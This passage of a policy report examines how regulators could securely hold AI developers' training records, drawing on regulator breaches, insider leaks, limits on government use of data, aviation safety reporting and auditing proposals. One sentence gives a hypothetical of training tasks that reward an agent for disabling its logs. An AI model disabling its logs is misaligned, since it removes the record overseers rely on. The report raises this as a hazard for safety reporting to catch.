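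SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the controls at Security Level 3 (SL3) would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

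### Whether training records need the same protection

RAND left training data out of its 2024 report, partly because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell it to others. That reasoning holds for public data such as Wikipedia, but not for the proportions in which developers mix their data or for privately written tasks. The 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also excludes raw datasets, but it includes new methods of cleaning and selecting data among the secrets worth protecting.

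Small secrets are harder to protect than model weights. If hardware let only one megabyte a second leave a storage system, a thief would need about 15 months to copy a 40-terabyte dataset, but only a fiftieth of a second to copy 20 kilobytes, enough for a detailed table of the data mix. A person could also memorise the main figures. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation.

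Having no customers gives a custodian a big advantage over a developer. RAND's 2024 report assumes that a frontier model must be available online, which makes it hard to isolate. A few officials might consult an archive of training records a few times a month, so the custodian could keep it offline with little inconvenience.

SL3 is a sensible minimum for everything the custodian stores, because every official with access is a potential insider. The exact data mix and the reinforcement learning tasks probably justify SL4, since foreign intelligence services might want them. Whole datasets are best left with the developer.

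SL4 would be hard on staff, though. The version that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for protecting know-how includes strict travel rules and searches when staff leave the workplace. Staff must also report relationships and can work remotely only from approved locations. A regulator that already struggles to match AI companies' salaries would find it even harder to hire experts on those terms. Applying the rules only to the few people who open the most sensitive compartments would help.

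### How hackers have breached regulators

None of the following breaches exposed AI training records, but several reached companies' confidential documents.

| Body | How the hackers got in | What they could reach | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2016 | A defect in custom software | Companies' unpublished earnings | Staff found it the same year |
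| European Medicines Agency (EMA), 2020 | Never fully explained in public | Vaccine makers' documents and internal emails | Reportedly more than a month |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 2024 | A flaw in a remote-access product | Chemical plants' security plans | About three days |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), disclosed in 2025 | A compromised administrator account | Emails about banks' finances | More than a year and a half |
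| European Commission, January 2026 | An attack on the system that manages staff phones | Staff names and phone numbers | Not public |
| European Commission, March 2026 | An access key stolen through a tampered security tool | Data from its public websites | About five days |

The SEC regulates US stock markets, and companies file their reports through its EDGAR system. Companies could send test filings to check that EDGAR would accept them, and some of these contained real, unannounced results. According to the SEC (2019), a Ukrainian hacker got past the login controls and passed these files to traders. The traders traded before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million.

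SEC technicians fixed the defect in 2016 and reported it to the government's computer emergency team, but information spread slowly within the agency. Clayton (2017), in *Examining the SEC's Agenda, Operations, and Budget*, told Congress that he learned of the intrusion in August 2017, three months after becoming chairman, and only because of an enforcement investigation. He informed the public in September. Piwowar (2017), in *Statement on Cybersecurity*, wrote that he too had only just learned of it, although he had been acting chairman earlier that year. The SEC at first believed that the hackers had not accessed personal data, but later found two people's social security numbers in a stolen file.

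The agency's inspector general later found that some preventive controls were missing or did not work, and that the SEC had no effective process for handling incidents. *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (Hoecker, 2018) reports 14 recommendations to fix these problems. The SEC also stopped collecting Social Security numbers and birth dates on several forms that didn't need them, which was probably the most reliable fix because hackers can't steal data from the SEC that it never collected.

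The traders' suspiciously well-timed trades helped investigators identify them. Two of the traders and a company that one of them controlled settled with the SEC in 2020, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020). A rival that trained a model on a stolen data mix would leave no comparable public record.

The EMA breach shows that thieves can also alter what they steal. The agency evaluates medicines for the EU, and the hackers mainly wanted its files on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. The EMA found that they had entered only one computer application, but through it they reached documents belonging to several companies. The agency then informed those companies. In January 2021, stolen emails about the vaccine evaluations appeared online. Euronews (2021) reported that the hackers had changed some of them in ways that could undermine trust in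 vaccines.

An AI developer could face the same problem if someone leaked a doctored composition document that seemed to show a failed virology filter. The developer could disprove it by publishing the original, but that would expose the document's other secret contents. If the developer had committed to the original with a salted Merkle tree, it could reveal only the disputed line and prove that it came from the original.

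CISA's case is more encouraging about encryption than about deletion. The agency ran a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to submit security plans and lists of their weaknesses. In January 2024 hackers got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, whose flaws CISA had been warning others about. The agency found no sign that they had taken any data, and the files were encrypted with keys that the hackers could not reach from the machine they controlled. It still had to warn the plants and many people, and did so five months later.

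Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the attack. CISA understandably kept the records while it hoped for a renewal, but this left the chemical companies exposed to a breach after the programme had ended. A law on AI training records could avoid this by stating what happens to the records if the law lapses.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, suffered the longest known intrusion of the six. Bloomberg reported that hackers had read about 150,000 emails from roughly 100 officials' accounts since mid-2023. The OCC discovered the intrusion in February 2025, after Microsoft alerted it to unusual activity. Some of the emails discussed the financial condition of individual banks. The OCC's examination systems may have protected the bank files well, but they could not protect what officials wrote about those files in emails.

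JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly cut back on the information they sent to the OCC electronically. Banks can't refuse an examiner, but they have some choice about how to answer, such as showing a document on their own premises. The reported cutback is the best evidence among these cases that a leak makes companies less forthcoming.

The March 2026 breach at the European Commission is a useful warning, although neither it nor the other 2026 breach there involved a system meant to hold investigation files. The EU institutions' security team traced the March attack to a tampered version of Trivy, a program the Commission was using to look for security flaws. An isolated archive would have been much harder to attack this way, because a stolen key is of little use when the system it opens has no outside connection.

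### An insider at the tax agency

Unlike hackers, insiders don't have to break in. Charles Littlejohn worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Prosecutors said he returned to this work in 2017 to obtain President Trump's tax returns.

Littlejohn's job gave him access to a huge database of taxpayers. In 2018 he ran broad searches that included Trump's records, so that no query would appear to target one person. The IRS had controls to detect and stop large downloads, but he avoided them by uploading the files to a private website he controlled. He later stored data on personal devices, including an iPod. He gave Trump's returns to the *New York Times*, then took more than 15 years of records on thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to the news organisation ProPublica.

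Several controls failed. Littlejohn, a contractor, could search far more records than he needed, nobody had to approve a search, and a computer that could open tax returns could also send files to an outside website. The logs helped to identify him later but did not stop him. The public learned of the leak from news stories published in 2020 and 2021.

Littlejohn pleaded guilty in 2023 and received five years in prison, the maximum for his offence and five times the maximum under the Trade Secrets Act. Tougher penalties might not have deterred him. He told the judge that he had expected to end up in court and had believed the public should see the records. An official who thought an AI company was hiding a serious danger might make the same choice.

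The IRS told Congress in 2025 that the leak had affected more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses. It says it has since restricted access to sensitive data, expanded monitoring and made it harder to move data out of its systems. In January 2026 the Treasury Department cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen, which had condemned Littlejohn's actions.

Regulators' outside experts can be a similar weak point. Hoecker describes an audit of 21 contracts that the SEC's enforcement lawyers used to hire accountants, economists and other specialists. More than half of the 113 people who worked on them either signed a secrecy agreement after starting or never signed one. On one contract, 11 people signed an average of 305 days late. The auditors found no sign that unauthorised people had seen the information. The AI Office will also rely on outside experts and could easily make the same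 mistake of letting them work without signed agreements.

These problems can last for years. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2024 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation of the FISMA of 2014* (2024) still recommended better checks on who may use removable drives, regular training for users with special privileges, and better handling of certain incidents.

### Whether developers are any safer

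AI developers have had breaches too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the *New York Times* reported the breach more than a year later.

In 2022 and 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He avoided immediate detection by pasting the contents into a notes app, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to his personal account. Like Littlejohn, he got around controls for detecting more obvious ways of copying. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

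Thieves can also reach confidential information through contractors. Mercor, which hires specialists to create training data for leading AI companies, confirmed a breach in spring 2026 that began with tampered open-source software. Meta reportedly paused its work with the company. Security researchers blamed the tampering on the same group that had altered Trivy, so a single hacking campaign reached both an AI regulator and a supplier to the companies it regulates.

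It is hard to say whether AI developers or regulators are more secure. The largest developers can spend far more on security than a regulator, but thousands of their employees need to use the company's code and data every day. Public bodies may also look less secure than they are, because they often have to report breaches that a private company could keep quiet.

In any case, a second copy adds to the risk even if its holder is the more careful of the two. Suppose that a secret has a 5 per cent chance of leaking from its developer each year and a 2 per cent chance of leaking from the custodian. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

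1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%.

The custodian has added 1.9 percentage points. If the developer's own risk were 30 per cent, the same custodian would add only 1.4.

### Why the breaches do not give a leak rate

A list of known breaches can't provide a real figure to replace that invented 2 per cent, because many thefts never become public. RAND reports that most sophisticated intruders stay hidden for years, and that national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never been revealed. The list also omits regulators that haven't been breached, so it doesn't show how many institutions were at risk or for how long.

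Suppose someone counted five breaches at 50 regulators over ten years, a rate of 1 per cent a year for each regulator. If only one breach in five becomes public, the true rate is 5 per cent. If all the breaches were also at the 20 regulators that held anything worth stealing, the rate for those 20 is 12.5 per cent. For the earlier example of a €2 billion secret held by the custodian for five years, the expected loss would be €98 million at the lowest rate and €974 million at the highest. The expected fine for withholding the secret was €120 million, so the developer's best choice depends on which assumptions it believes.

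The cases also differ too much to average. A breach of staff phone numbers is weak evidence about the safety of an offline archive, and hackers' methods have changed a great deal since 2016. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because a custodian with a 12.5 per cent risk of a leak each year would have a slightly better than even chance of going five years without one.

Developers could learn more about a custodian's security from a staged attack. Before receiving any real records, the custodian could fill its system with fake ones and pay an independent team to try to steal them, with some of the team posing as employees. Developers could then compare the time and money a theft took with RAND's security levels.

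## Limits on how governments may use the records

Encryption and background checks protect training records from people who have no right to see them, but they don't stop a government that lawfully holds the records from using them for something else. A purpose limit addresses this risk by forbidding an authority that collects information for one purpose to use it for any other.

If a safety regulator holds a developer's training records, other parts of government could use them for purposes other than safety. A prosecutor might want to search them for books from a bulk download, since large-scale copyright infringement can be a crime. An intelligence agency could study the filter rules to learn how to slip poisoned text into the training data for a foreign company's next model. An industry ministry could pass the data mix to a struggling domestic developer. A politician who disliked a chatbot's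 answers could check which news sites the quality filter had discarded, then threaten the company with an investigation.

The public might welcome some of these uses, particularly the prosecution of a serious crime. But a developer that expects such uses may decide it would lose less by withholding its records.

### How US statistical law limits use

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses as well as households, and the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) lists trade secrets among the information the bureau must protect. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces the main rules, which date from long before AI. A broader law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), covers data that any federal agency collects only for statistics and promises to keep confidential.

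| | Title 13 | CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Statistics | Statistics |
| Who may see individual records | Sworn staff, including temporary staff and approved researchers who take the oath | Officers, employees and agents of the agency who have sworn to follow the rules |
| What the law rules out | Publications that identify a respondent; use of census reports as evidence without consent | Regulatory, law enforcement or other uses that affect a particular respondent; release under public records law |
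| Maximum penalty for wrongful disclosure | Five years in prison and a $5,000 fine | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

Outside researchers can use confidential census data only for an approved project, usually at a secure data centre. They undergo a background check and fingerprinting, and must keep the data confidential for life. Approval normally takes 12 to 24 weeks.

Both criminal penalties are for disclosing information. The text of CIPSEA on GovInfo defines the offence as wilfully disclosing information to a person or agency "not entitled to receive it". An official who misuses a record without showing it to anyone may break the purpose limit but escape the criminal penalty. A law on training records should cover misuse too, especially if one department both tests models and has other powers over their developers.

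A purpose limit on the custodian's copy may also be useless if another agency can get the same document from the company. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could make the St. Regis Paper Company hand over its own copies of its census reports. Congress closed this gap the following year by protecting those copies, according to the statutory notes on Justia, a legal website. Investigators can still obtain the company's ordinary accounts. An AI law could likewise protect the document that a developer writes for its regulator but still let courts demand the underlying logs and datasets. If the law protected those too, a developer could hide evidence of wrongdoing from everyone else by giving it to the safety regulator.

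Copying these laws unchanged would not work, however. CIPSEA forbids using records for a "nonstatistical purpose", which the definition reproduced by the Bureau of Labor Statistics says includes any regulatory use that affects a particular respondent. Under that rule, a safety regulator that discovered a failed virology filter could publish an industry average but could not order the developer to fix its model. An AI statute would have to explicitly permit safety enforcement and forbid every other use.

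A rule limiting how governments use the records would also need an exception for lying. CIPSEA's section on false statements, available on GovInfo, lets an agency give a respondent's information to law enforcement to prosecute the respondent for supplying false statistics. This exception is fairly safe because it doesn't threaten honest respondents.

### The census and Japanese Americans

The worst known failure of census confidentiality happened during the Second World War. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented it in papers from 2000 onwards.

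President Roosevelt's proclamation for the 1940 census assured people that answering could not harm them. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau quickly produced counts of people of Japanese ancestry for the military, in some cities down to the block. It also lent the army a senior statistician. The counts helped the army plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps.

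The counts contained no names, so the Census Bureau could say that it had kept its promise of confidentiality. Releasing individual records required a change in the law. In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act let the Commerce Secretary give these records to other agencies for use in the war. Seltzer and Anderson reported in 2007 that the Bureau had used this power in August 1943 to give the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau fulfilled the request in about a week. The power lapsed in 1947.

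A purpose limit for training records should cover conclusions drawn from the records as well as the records themselves. A custodian could keep every developer's file confidential and still tell an intelligence agency which data contractor most developers used, and that contractor would be a good place to plant poisoned examples.

The change of law is much harder to guard against. People answered the census under one set of rules, and Congress later applied different rules to their answers. No wording in the original statute could have prevented this. The Bureau could have prevented it only by destroying the names, which would have made many later uses of the census impossible.

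### Tax records and immigration enforcement

A more recent case involved an existing exception. Federal law keeps tax information confidential but lets the IRS share some of it for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026), multiple IRS officials quit as a result.

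The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289. The law requires an agency to include the taxpayer's address in its request and allows only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case to receive the answer. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the answers.

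About 90 per cent of the matches came from comparing names and taxpayer numbers. For these people, the IRS checked ICE's address field only for a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a postal code. Some of the addresses read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures had potentially inadequate addresses.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington let the written agreement stand because the tax code allows the IRS to disclose addresses. The judges found nothing in the text that restricts large-scale requests for addresses alone, which the challengers argued Congress had never intended. They also gave little weight to the IRS's earlier interpretations of the law.

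In September another panel of the same court upheld an order against the data exchange. The panel held that the procedure was probably illegal because it did not require ICE to supply an address or limit who received the data. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's warning that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful violations.

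A separate order, issued by a Massachusetts judge in February 2026, forbids ICE from using the IRS data it had received. The government has appealed. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the appeals judges suggested in October that the government's argument could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns.

The statute did restrain the government, unlike census law in 1942. But the IRS had already handed over the addresses in summer 2025, roughly six months before the Massachusetts order. If a government passed a data mix to a domestic developer, the harm could occur much faster.

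Criminal penalties are also a weaker check on official policy than on a rogue employee. Charles Littlejohn, the contractor who leaked tax returns to journalists, went to prison under the law that protects these addresses. But the Justice Department decides whether to bring such charges, and in this case it was defending the data sharing in court.

The court's order requires the IRS to notify the judge before sharing more data under this exception, and allows the notice to be sealed so that it does not alert suspects. A similar rule would work well for AI. A custodian of training records could give a court the same kind of notice before passing anything to another agency, even when the reason for the transfer was secret.

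### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation solved a similar problem by keeping reports from the authority that could punish the people who filed them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

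The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA therefore began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
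2. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of the name. It also removes other details that could identify the reporter.
4. It adds the account to a public database and warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

NASA, which receives the safety reports, has no power to punish pilots, and an FAA regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement. The rule does not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation within ten days, if it was unintentional and the person had no recent violations. NASA says it has received more than two million reports without revealing a reporter's identity.

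An AI version could collect warnings from developers and their employees. A warning might say, for example, that a contractor's reinforcement learning tasks reward an agent for disabling its logs, and the contractor's other customers could then check their own tasks. However, hiding the source would be much harder than in aviation, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but perhaps a dozen frontier developers. A report that mentioned a model's size or release month might identify the developer.

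ASRS also accepts reports without inspecting the evidence behind them, so a similar system for AI would be a poor way to check a filter's miss rate or settle a claim of copying, which require the custodian to know whose records it is reading. If the exception for crimes covered every crime, a developer might never report a dataset that contained pirated books. Limiting the exception to a short list of serious offences, such as deliberately helping someone build a weapon, would discourage fewer reports.

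### The secret framework under Executive Order 14409

US policy on frontier AI in 2026 has moved in the opposite direction from ASRS, by giving a role to agencies with many other interests. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

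The order does not mention training records, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that participants could face more probing questions about their training data.

Access comes with "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, intellectual property and use, so the framework may limit what agencies can use the information for. Outsiders cannot check, because the White House has kept the framework secret. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer would have to rely on another law or a contract if an agency misused what it learned.

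The agencies involved have other uses for the information. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that reviews a model may therefore also want to buy it, and knowing which hacking tasks were used in training could help the agency with its own hacking. Developers thus have a reason to ask for a written limit on how agencies use the information, although none of this proves misuse.

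The government has reasonable arguments for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn from them which abilities American officials find most worrying. The order is also presented as an alternative to heavy regulation and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that governments may review dangerous technology before its release, but argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that they can keep test methods secret and still publish the rules. For instance, export controls on encryption have long used published key lengths to tell companies which products need review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the US administration to publish the criteria for which models are covered, how long a review can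 last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn.

Other critics worry about favouritism. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics asked for the framework to be published. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies face a lawsuit over the framework.

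The framework was still secret in October, when Democrats in Congress pressed the White House for answers (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing and asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could face conflicting demands from Washington and the AI Office.

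These objections matter for purpose limits. The taxpayers' groups could sue because they knew about the IRS agreement and could compare it with a public statute. Here, only the government and the companies it has briefed can make that comparison.

### The export directive against Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the administration showed how much power it already had over developers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily cut off only some customers, so it suspended access for everyone. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days.

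The administration cited technologies essential to national security and a flaw that might let adversaries get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed about the flaw. The company and the government had other disputes, including one with the Defense Department over using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

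Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops rival models, so a developer might reasonably fear that competitors could influence what officials do with its secrets.

The public record does not show that the government used Anthropic's training records against it, or that the directive was a reprisal. The flaw may have been serious, and a government that discovers a dangerous model needs the power to act quickly. A purpose limit should leave that power intact, but it could require officials to state which safety finding justified an order, so that a court could later tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment for an unrelated dispute.

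RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's, in which a public law sets out what the AI Office may demand. Officials can still abuse powers defined in a public law, but a company can more easily show that they have exceeded them.

Title 13, the US census law, expressly binds the Commerce Secretary, so Howard Lutnick may not use a company's census return to decide on an export order. No equivalent statute limits how his department uses what AI developers tell its testing centre, CAISI.

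### Who directs CAISSI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but little formal power. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to it. NASA's role in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is similar in that respect, but NASA is further removed than CAISI from the officials who can punish.

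In May the US government's AI-testing unit announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models. CNN reports that the unit deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that officials then told the unit to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. CNN also reports that some officials wanted to move testing to the NSA, while others replied that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

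By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, with the aim of keeping the United States ahead. Clayton is therefore responsible for both intelligence and a large part of industrial policy on AI.

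In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

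Both effects are possible, and central direction helps in an emergency, when agencies might otherwise give a developer conflicting orders. For a custodian of secrets, though, the informality is the most worrying part, because an official who answers a casual question from the White House about a developer's data may leave no record. A formal transfer of authority would at least leave documents showing who could ask for what.

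### Which limits last

Developers keep valuable secrets for years, so a promise has to survive new officials and, if possible, new laws.

| Limit | If the leadership changes | If Congress changes the law |
|---|---|---|
| Agency policy or custom | New leaders can drop it | No protection |
| Terms of an executive order | A president can revoke them | No protection |
| Contract with the developer | Remains binding | Congress can override it, but the government may owe damages |
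| Purpose limit in a statute | Remains binding, but someone has to discover a breach and sue | Congress can repeal it, even for records already held |
| Custodian with no power to punish | Helps if leaders cannot direct its staff | Congress can abolish it or merge it with an enforcement agency |
| Custodian that holds no copy | Nothing to misuse | Nothing to misuse, but a new law could demand the records from the developer |

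A contract with the government can still protect a company after Congress changes the law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after a change in banking law broke regulators' agreements with savings banks. *Monsanto* gives similar protection to companies that rely on a statutory promise of secrecy. Both rulings would help a developer more if the government gave its data mix to a rival than if the government prosecuted it, because a prosecution does not destroy the value of the secret.

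A statute is still the best protection when leaders change, if it lists the permitted uses, covers internal misuse and requires notice to a court before any transfer. The IRS case suggests that judges will enforce specific conditions and ignore what Congress may have vaguely intended. A rule that limits training records to named investigators working on a named safety case would therefore be stronger than one that allows sharing for "AI security".

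Only the measure in the last row of the table protects records if a legislature later changes the law. If inspectors take no copies and custodians delete files promptly, a future government will have little to seize. NASA can't reveal the names on old ASRS reports because it didn't keep them. A new law could reach any copies a private auditor kept. It could also reach the developer's own records, but the government would have to demand them openly, and the developer could contest the demand in court.

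## Private auditors, divided custody and checks on the custodian

A private auditor doesn't spy, prosecute or promote a domestic industry, so it has fewer reasons than a government to misuse a developer's records. But it often depends on the company it audits for both money and access.

| Custodian | Who pays | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it | Who can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
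| Private audit firm | Usually the developer | The developer, perhaps from a licensed list | The developer; a licensing body can also bar it | Courts, and regulators if the law allows |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors, sometimes developers | The developer invites it | The developer can end access; donors can end funding | The same |
| Embedded evaluator | Its own organisation or the developer | The developer, by contract | The developer, unless the contract prevents it | The same, but most records stay with the developer |
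| Divided custody | Ideally a levy on all developers | A different authority for each body | A different authority for each body | Courts, but they need orders against at least two bodies |

Donor funding solves only part of the problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that an evaluator may avoid harsh findings because it wants access to the company's next model.

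A developer that uses its own internal auditors does not have to share its secrets with another organisation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that in-house teams reduce security risks but face more doubts about their independence. Such a team could help a company's directors, but a sceptical regulator would probably want an outside auditor.

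### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

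The original text set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then.

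The Accord is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. The controls cover training, so an auditor would have good reason to ask for training records, but the reported terms give the auditor no right to see them. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if that auditor never sees any training data.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would give auditors a legal right to the records they need. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and the bill's referral to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of audit.

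| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (figures for the past three years) | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Main question | Does the developer follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Auditor | Any competent third party the developer hires | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed and the developer hires |
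| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |
| Security rules | The developer may require on-site reading and restrict notes and copies | Restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |

In a compliance audit, the auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence. It would also do so if models the verifier had approved proved unsafe, unless the developer had ignored adequate warning from the verifier.

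Supporters see licensed verification as a market. The newsletter Policy Gradients predicts that the bill will attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts, who would build track records as verifiers. But developers would choose among the licensed verifiers, and some might prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence is a reasonable defence against leniency, though it may work only after something has gone wrong.

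The bill is weaker on secrecy. A licensed verifier must keep its unredacted reports and the materials supporting them for at least five years. At the 2 per cent yearly leak risk assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 9.6 per cent. The verifier must also show these materials to the Commerce Department and the Attorney General on request, and the section on verification does not limit the purposes for which either may use them. Private custody would therefore do little to prevent other government uses. Both risks would be lower if the developer kept most of the supporting records under seal and the verifier kept hashes of them.

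### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works at a developer's premises and on its systems for weeks or months. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the government, and a plant can't choose or dismiss them.

In September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to:

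- use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements
- limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of their funding
- give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

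Most of these conditions protect the evaluator from the company. The company also needs protection, because an evaluator with a senior employee's access could learn the data mix and be working at a rival a month later.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is an odd choice by the update's standards, because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

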